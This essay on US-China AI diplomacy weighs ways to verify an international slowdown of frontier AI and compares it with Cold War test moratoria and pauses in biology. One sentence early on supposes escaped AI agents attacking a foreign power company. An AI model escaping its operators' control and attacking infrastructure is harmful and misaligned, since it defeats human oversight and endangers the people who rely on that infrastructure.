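Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei's essay. The two governments agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. Both governments described the dialogue as a chance to "exchange views on risks and benefits", in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The statements nearly match, except that the American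 one calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If escaped American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company, the US government could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack. But the channel does not limit what either country builds, and even a government that intended to race would want one.

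A news report carried in ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) called the visit "more pomp than substance". It contrasted Xi, who said that AI must develop under human control, with Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity. The two men met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's account of the meeting was short and added little.

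These talks do not show that China would refuse to slow down, because the American administration opposes slowing down and has had little reason to ask. Bessent said the Chinese won't pause, but a Chinese official could say the same of the Americans. The American public is more receptive to a slowdown. An October poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) found that 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, though the question did not mention China.

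### Finding a hidden training run

The most detailed plan for verifying compliance with an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on frontier training's need for thousands of expensive, specialised chips. It combines several verification methods because each has gaps.

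| Method | What works now | What needs development | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Tracking new chips from a few manufacturers | A reliable count of chips already sold | Smuggled chips, or chips from an undeclared factory |
| Data centre inspections | Visits to known sites | Ways to check the work without revealing secrets | Undeclared sites |
| Power monitoring | Finding very large sites | Telling training from other work | Small sites |
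| On-chip mechanisms | Early versions of remote checks | Tamper-resistant hardware that both countries trust | Older chips, or chips whose owners refuse updates |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secure ways for staff to report | Protection for people in both countries | Small, loyal teams |

**Chip counts** must be nearly complete. Suppose a country has two million AI chips and inspectors find 99 per cent of them. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, the missing 20,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues therefore want factories to declare new chips, and intelligence agencies and police to track down existing ones. They think voluntary declarations will not be enough, because they expect each country to assume that the other is hiding some chips.

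Inspectors can check that chips are where a country says they are, but they also need to know what the chips are doing. The draft agreement initially gives inspectors continuing physical access, which risks exposing commercial and military secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for futuristic technology. This would extend embedded evaluators to China. The approach could work well at known companies, but it would not find a secret government project elsewhere. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret projects probably did not exist yet, but might emerge once governments understood what superintelligence could do for them.

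**Power use** can reveal a large site but not its purpose. 周 mentions a 75-megawatt data centre in Finland with room for 60,000 chips, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would draw 12.5 megawatts and could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. An electricity company would notice the demand but could not easily tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Over a year, such a site would use about one part in 5,000 of the roughly 565 terawatt-hours that the consulting firm Gartner forecasts for the world's data centres in 2026.

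**On-chip mechanisms** could report a chip's location or whether it was training a model, which would reduce the need for site visits. They are not ready yet, and China would have to trust hardware designed by its rival. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in a chip it sold in China, after members of Congress proposed location tracking for exported chips. The two governments would be more likely to accept a mechanism that both had designed and tested.

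**Whistleblowers** could help verify an agreement without any new technology. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, so governments could interview many of them. But an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret national project could face prison in either country. American companies also leak more to the press than Chinese companies, so China would probably learn more this way than the United States would.

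A country can look for chips and power plants from outside, but it needs the other country's consent for inspections and on-chip mechanisms. josefely makes a similar division between unilateral and bilateral methods. Using both kinds together can make cheating much riskier. If chip tracking had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a hidden project, power monitoring 30 per cent and whistleblowers 40 per cent, and the methods failed independently, the project would have only a 21 per cent chance of escaping all three. The methods may not fail independently, because a government that can hide a site's chips may also be able to disguise its power supply and choose loyal staff.

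A forbidden training run has to be discovered early enough for other governments to respond. The draft agreement lets countries keep their existing chips for permitted uses, so a country that openly left the agreement could start such a run quickly. Inspectors would know, but other governments would have little time to impose sanctions or apply other pressure.

### When training needs fewer chips

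Any fixed limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. It can also fall suddenly, as when the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It also bans groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. These rules fit today's algorithms fairly well. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. But after three years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate, 16 chips could reach the same capability in about 67 days. After a little more than four years, reaching that capability would take fewer than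 10²² operations and need no approval.

The draft agreement therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Inspectors would allow medium-sized training runs to use only approved methods and would treat any unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. But a new idea is still far easier to hide than a data centre. The plan also includes interviewing researchers, which assumes that humans do most of the work. As AI does more of the research, a secret project could need fewer people who might reveal it.

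Scher and colleagues accept that research bans are normally a bad idea and that waiting could make their plan unworkable. A government could lower the thresholds each year instead of banning research, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. A short slowdown would avoid most of this problem, because algorithms would improve less before it ended.

### Amodei's ladder of agreements

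Amodei's September essay described a series of international agreements, starting with those he considers most feasible. ABC News describes three levels of agreement, and the table adds what each would require.

| Agreement | What each country gives up | What the other has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons | Little that it would openly defend | Safeguards on models, and secret weapons work |
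| Test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body | Some time and secrecy | Whether the tested model is the one in use |
| Set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Some of its research speed | How developers use their newest models internally |

The order reflects how much each country has to give up, not how easily inspectors can catch a violation. A ban on weapons is easy to sign, but inspectors could miss secret laboratories. Tests before release are easier to check, at least for models that developers make public. But they would miss the models that worry Amodei most, which developers may use for research long before selling them.

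Of the three, only a speed limit on self-improvement directly slows development. It is also the hardest to check by counting chips, because a chip running a finished model for AI research looks much like one running it for a customer. Inspectors would need records of who used each model and for what. A country would have to give foreign auditors the kind of access that OpenAI and Anthropic have only begun to give American evaluators.

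Amodei compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. He argues that countries would give up little strategic advantage by accepting one. This is reasonable if both sides comply, but the gains from secret AI self-improvement could compound, unlike the advantage from hiding a few missiles.

In *Qiushi*, 青原 also recommends starting with easy subjects, cooperating first on climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and everyday services, and moving to harder subjects once trust has grown. These projects are easier than any of Amodei's agreements, but neither country would learn from them how to inspect a data centre. Testing each other's safeguards against biological misuse might be a better first project, since it is close to public health and would give inspectors some practice.

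### Pause first, or negotiate first?

Lifland would start with an American pause, before any negotiations. He gives two examples of deals to negotiate, one of which is the draft by Scher and colleagues. If talks failed, he would also have the United States look for ways to slow China's progress.

The weakness of pausing first is that it sets a deadline for negotiations. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, while the AI Futures Project estimates about a year. Negotiators would have to write inspection rules in that time or accept a simple temporary freeze while they kept talking.

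Domestic limits would be a less drastic start. The AI Futures Project put international coordination before serious domestic regulation in its scenario *AI 2040*, but later suggested that the United States might start with domestic rules and then extend them abroad. *America First* questions whether the United States needs China's agreement, arguing that only one country can produce a frontier model. Recent Chinese models make that claim less plausible, although some of their progress depends on American models.

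The draft agreement would go much further than Amodei's ladder. The United States and China would lead an executive council and try to bring in nearly every other country. The agreement would last until researchers had been reliably solving alignment problems for years, which might take decades. Its ban on large training runs would prevent DeepSeek from training its R1 model again, since that took about four times the permitted computing power.

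Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their proposed agreement: people would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and governments could abuse the monitoring powers. They also say that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it. They propose to begin with transparency and trust-building measures, which are closer to Amodei's position than their final goal is.

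Which step should come first depends on why China has not slowed. If the Chinese government doubts American intentions, a visible US pause could change its mind. If it does not believe that advanced AI is dangerous, a pause would mostly give Chinese developers time to catch up, and shared research on AI accidents would be a better start.

### Export controls as a bargaining chip

American export controls could help an agreement by keeping AI chips scarce and easier to track. They could also give the United States something to offer in return for cooperation. For example, it could sell more chips to Chinese data centres that accepted inspectors, and stop if the inspectors found a secret training run.

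Amodei does not propose this trade. In his November essay, he asks the United States to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", and he applauds the new incident channel. His position is consistent, since the controls protect the lead that lets democracies slow down. But China would have to agree to limit itself while the United States kept the better chips. A government that expected a slowdown to keep it permanently behind would have good reason to refuse, however much it feared AI.

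青原 blames repeated unilateral export controls for destroying trust and holding back joint risk assessment. The complaint is self-interested, but easing the controls is something China wants and the United States could offer. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the idea of governing AI through computing power, and criticises the wider story that the first country to reach human-level AI wins everything. Anyone who believes that story will find it hard to give up chips or a lead in exchange for a promise.

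Export controls can also make verification harder. Smugglers will not register their chips with an international inspector. The controls also give China more reason to build its own chip factories, whose output American officials cannot count from sales records. The draft agreement avoids some of these problems by aiming export controls mainly at countries that do not join.

### Believing that a deal is impossible

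Pessimism about China can be self-fulfilling. Suppose both governments have the payoffs in Alder's first table, where slowing down makes sense only if the rival has at least a two-thirds chance of doing so. If each government puts that chance at 60 per cent, both race and confirm each other's doubts. With the same payoffs but estimates of 70 per cent, both slow down and confirm each other's trust.

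Confidence that the other country will cooperate would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, and it can do harm if it is wrong. A government should therefore test that belief in low-risk ways, such as proposing a joint inspection of one data centre in each country.

Some companies have encouraged pessimism about an agreement between the United States and China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for citing the danger of a more advanced Chinese Communist Party as one reason for Anthropic to help the United States. In June 2026 there were reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, "presumably against China and Iran", according to CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. That work may be defensible, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a slowdown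 proposed by Anthropic was meant to protect both countries.

Companies have also done a little to make a deal possible. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July statement, and the evaluators inside both companies are learning how to check a developer's work while protecting its secrets. However, endorsing the statement does not create tools for verifying a deal, and the evaluators' agreements do not include China.

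*The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* imagines a president who suddenly takes superintelligence seriously and asks whether the companies can slow down and whether China would join. In this scenario, some companies reply that they have no good plan because competitors might undercut them. A developer could prepare a better answer without waiting for either government. It could let independent engineers try to hide a training run in one of its data centres while others try to find it, then publish the methods that worked. Chinese researchers could repeat the exercise in China, so neither country would have to trust the other's results.

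## Earlier moratoria and arms agreements

Governments and scientists have held back dangerous work before, sometimes alone and sometimes on condition that others did the same. Two cases from the Cold War and two from biology show that such restraint is possible. They cannot show how likely it is, because all four are well known as cases where somebody did hold back, and nobody has counted the occasions when people considered a pause and carried on.

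### The nuclear test moratorium

By the mid-1950s, fallout from hydrogen bomb tests had made a test ban popular around the world. In October 1954 the British diplomat Harold Caccia suggested to the Americans that the West could propose a moratorium for its propaganda value, with no risk that Moscow would accept. Washington decided against it. Goertzel accuses Amodei of designing his slowdown to fail, and Caccia's suggestion shows that officials have at least considered such a trick.

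Early American offers to suspend nuclear tests came with many conditions. In his *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension* (1957), Eisenhower offered to stop testing for up to two years, but only as part of a wider disarmament agreement.

In March 1958 the Soviet Union became the first to announce that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, but it reserved the right to resume if the West continued. It had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so the Soviets lost little by stopping and could blame the United States when the pause failed. Eisenhower complained in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) that the promise came "in bold headlines" and the condition "in small type". The Americans went ahead with their tests, and the Soviets resumed theirs that autumn.

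A joint pause became possible in August 1958, when experts from both sides, meeting in Geneva, agreed that a network of about 170 control posts could monitor a test ban. The next day, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States would renew the pause each year if inspections were working and the two sides were making progress on disarmament.

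Eisenhower's advisers also discussed a nine-month pause. According to the *Memorandum of Conference with the President* by Andrew Goodpaster, his staff secretary, the drawback was that the United States would seem to be stopping only until its next test series was ready. Anthropic's November delay is open to the same suspicion.

The start date gave both sides a reason to hurry their tests. A draft of the offer in Secretary of State Dulles's *Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN* would have started the pause on 1 October. The final version started it with the talks, on 31 October, and the United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before then. The Soviet Union was still testing in the first days of November. If Eisenhower had strictly applied the rule "we stop if they stop", the moratorium would have ended in its first week. Instead, he said in his *Statement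 by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet tests freed the United States from its promise but that it would keep to the pause for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped.

Nobody built the control posts, so each side relied on its own instruments, which could detect large explosions in the air but might miss small ones underground. New American data suggested that underground tests were even harder to detect than the Geneva experts had thought, but Soviet experts disputed this. The American pledge expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) blamed Soviet experts for the lack of progress and promised only to give notice before testing again. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not resume testing unless the West did. France, which had made no promise, tested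 its first bomb in February 1960.

On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It tested dozens more that autumn, including the largest ever built. Such a series takes months to prepare, and the moratorium gave outsiders no right to check for preparations. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks. The following March, President Kennedy said the experience had taught Americans "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

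In June 1963 Kennedy pledged that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. After years of failed talks, they succeeded by leaving out underground tests, which they could not agree how to verify. The treaty reduced fallout, but all three continued to develop weapons through underground testing. AI developers could make a similar agreement that restricts the release of new models, which everyone can see, but not internal research.

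Like a possible AI slowdown, the nuclear testing moratorium involved a few powerful participants who distrusted one another and would stop only if the others did. But a training run, unlike a hydrogen bomb exploding in the atmosphere, is not visible from another continent, so an AI moratorium without inspectors would be even weaker than the one that failed in 1961.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons regardless of what other countries did. He limited research to defence and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. Britain had already proposed a treaty against these weapons, but the Soviet Union wanted one that covered chemical weapons too. It dropped that demand in 1971, and countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Nixon's decision probably helped by removing doubt about whether the United States would join,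 although he did not start the process alone.

Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. His advisers considered them unreliable in battle, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had an interest in discouraging poorer countries from building a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A leading AI company would give up much more by slowing down, because the models it would hold back are its main product and the source of its advantage.

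The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders expanded their secret biological weapons programme soon after signing, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in their 2012 history, and it eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still making weapons too. Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons had not convinced them, and neither country had a way to check.

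The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept a secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe them. No senior scientist defected from the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989, seventeen years after the signing. This is a discouraging precedent for verification plans that rely on whistleblowers, because a country that ran a secret AI project for even two years could gain a decisive lead.

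Soviet cheating did not leave the United States insecure, because its nuclear deterrent still worked. A developer that paused AI research while a rival secretly continued would have no comparable protection. Anthropic made this point in June, in a passage that CFR quotes: "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

### Two pauses by biologists

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey virus into a common bacterium, after a colleague warned him that the virus caused tumours in rodents and that the bacterium lives in the human gut. By 1974 many more laboratories could combine DNA from different species. That July Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other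 would give them DNA from animal viruses. The pause was to last until researchers understood the hazards better or knew how to contain them.

The signers, several of them leaders in the field, committed themselves before they knew whether others would follow. There were no inspectors, but scientists knew roughly what their competitors were working on, and anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the result. Berg was not a neutral judge when he later wrote that everyone had observed the pause, but biologists had little to gain from a secret breach, since scientists win credit by publishing.

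About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments with precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the researchers it funded. AI companies' safety frameworks similarly call for stricter precautions as the danger increases, and Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use today.

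In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days so that governments and scientists could discuss it. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished the disputed experiments by then, and they published the results during the pause.

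Sixty days was far too short for governments to write rules, so the researchers extended the pause to just over a year. When they ended it, they said that work should resume only in countries that had settled their policies, which did not yet include the United States. The argument continued, and in 2014 the American government stopped funding some of this research for three years. Anthropic's six-week delay could also prove too short.

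In both cases, members of one small profession proposed the pause, obeyed it and noticed who else was obeying it. Governments controlled much of the funding, which made the later rules easy to enforce. Frontier AI developers are also a small community whose members know one another, but they keep their methods secret, earn money without publishing and do not depend on government grants.

### How many people, and how much money

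| Pause | Who had to hold back | What they gave up | How others could check | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Three governments | Tests of new weapons | With their own instruments, which could miss small underground tests | Almost three years |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | The United States, then every country in the treaty | Weapons of doubtful military value to the United States | They had no inspectors | It still stands, but the Soviet Union broke it for about twenty years |
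| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Molecular biologists everywhere | Some experiments | Through colleagues, journals and funders | Seven months |
| Influenza, 2012 | A few dozen researchers | One line of research | Through colleagues, journals and funders | A year |

A pause is probably easier when it needs few participants and they lose little money, but these cases are too few and too different to prove it. The nuclear moratorium had the fewest participants and lasted almost three years despite enormous military stakes. The DNA pause needed the cooperation of laboratories in many countries, and it succeeded partly because it required little of them.

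Few companies develop frontier AI, just as few governments took part in the nuclear moratorium, but far more money is at stake than in any of the four earlier cases. Stanford applied for a patent on recombinant DNA methods in November 1974, during the pause, but no industry yet existed whose investors might object. Berg wrote in 2008 that a meeting like Asilomar would be harder to repeat because so many biologists now worked for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already have customers, shareholders and very large bills for chips.

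All four cases give some support to going first. The Soviet pledge of 1958, Nixon's renunciation and Berg's letter each came before an agreement, and the influenza researchers stopped before governments had rules. This lends plausibility to Lifland's plan to pause first and then negotiate. But the superpowers' two sacrifices, the biggest of the four, led to lasting agreements only on weapons that the United States did not much want or on tests that everyone could detect.

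### Are speed limits like missile caps?

Amodei also compared an AI speed limit with Cold War arms agreements in an interview with CBS. He said that the United States and the Soviet Union "each had 10,000 nuclear missiles pointed at each other" and that both recognised this was too many, according to Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026). Each country did have about 10,000 long-range warheads in the 1980s, but carried them on only about 2,000 missiles and some bombers.

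Arms control shows that two governments can limit a dangerous technology without trusting or liking each other. It is a weaker guide to what they should limit, because a missile treaty caps the number of missiles, while a speed limit on AI would cap the rate of improvement. If each side may have 1,000 missiles and one hides another 100, it has 10 per cent more, and the other side can still retaliate. But if two countries agree to improve their AI by 5 per cent a month and one secretly improves by 10 per cent, its models will be 75 per cent better than the other's after a year and about three times as good after two.

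Missiles were also easier to count. The first agreement to cap them, in 1972, relied on satellite photographs of silos. But it limited launchers, not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union fitted more warheads to each missile. The number of American long-range warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. Kaplan expects a similar problem with a limit on perplexity, because developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning.

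Anthropic has pointed out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. It also warned that verification systems like the one for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles took decades to build, and that "We don’t have that long", as CFR reports. Missiles also have no peaceful use, whereas the same AI model can help a hospital or an army. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania, argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI, partly for reasons like this. One alternative it proposes is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

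A nuclear test ban is a closer parallel to an AI slowdown, because it slows the development of new weapons but lets each country keep those it has. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test underground weapons of more than 150 kilotons. They argued for years about how to measure an explosion from a distance, and the treaty did not come into force until 1990. OpenAI and Anthropic have only just started a similar argument about how to measure a model.

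The Soviet Union accepted missile caps once it had roughly caught up with the United States, but China has not caught up in AI. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Two days after Amodei's September essay, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to cut off its chips and widen the American lead.

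The Soviet Union signed arms agreements while the West restricted its access to advanced technology, so such restrictions do not rule out an agreement. But by then the Soviet Union could build all the missiles it needed, while China still wants American chips.

Amodei's comparison to a missile cap fits capability thresholds, which he also wants, better than it fits a shared speed limit. A missile cap was a ceiling that both sides could reach. If both countries improve their models at the same limited speed, the one in second place stays there. With thresholds, a Chinese developer could catch up with an American one waiting at the threshold, which would make the deal more attractive to Beijing and less attractive to anyone in Washington who wants to keep the lead.
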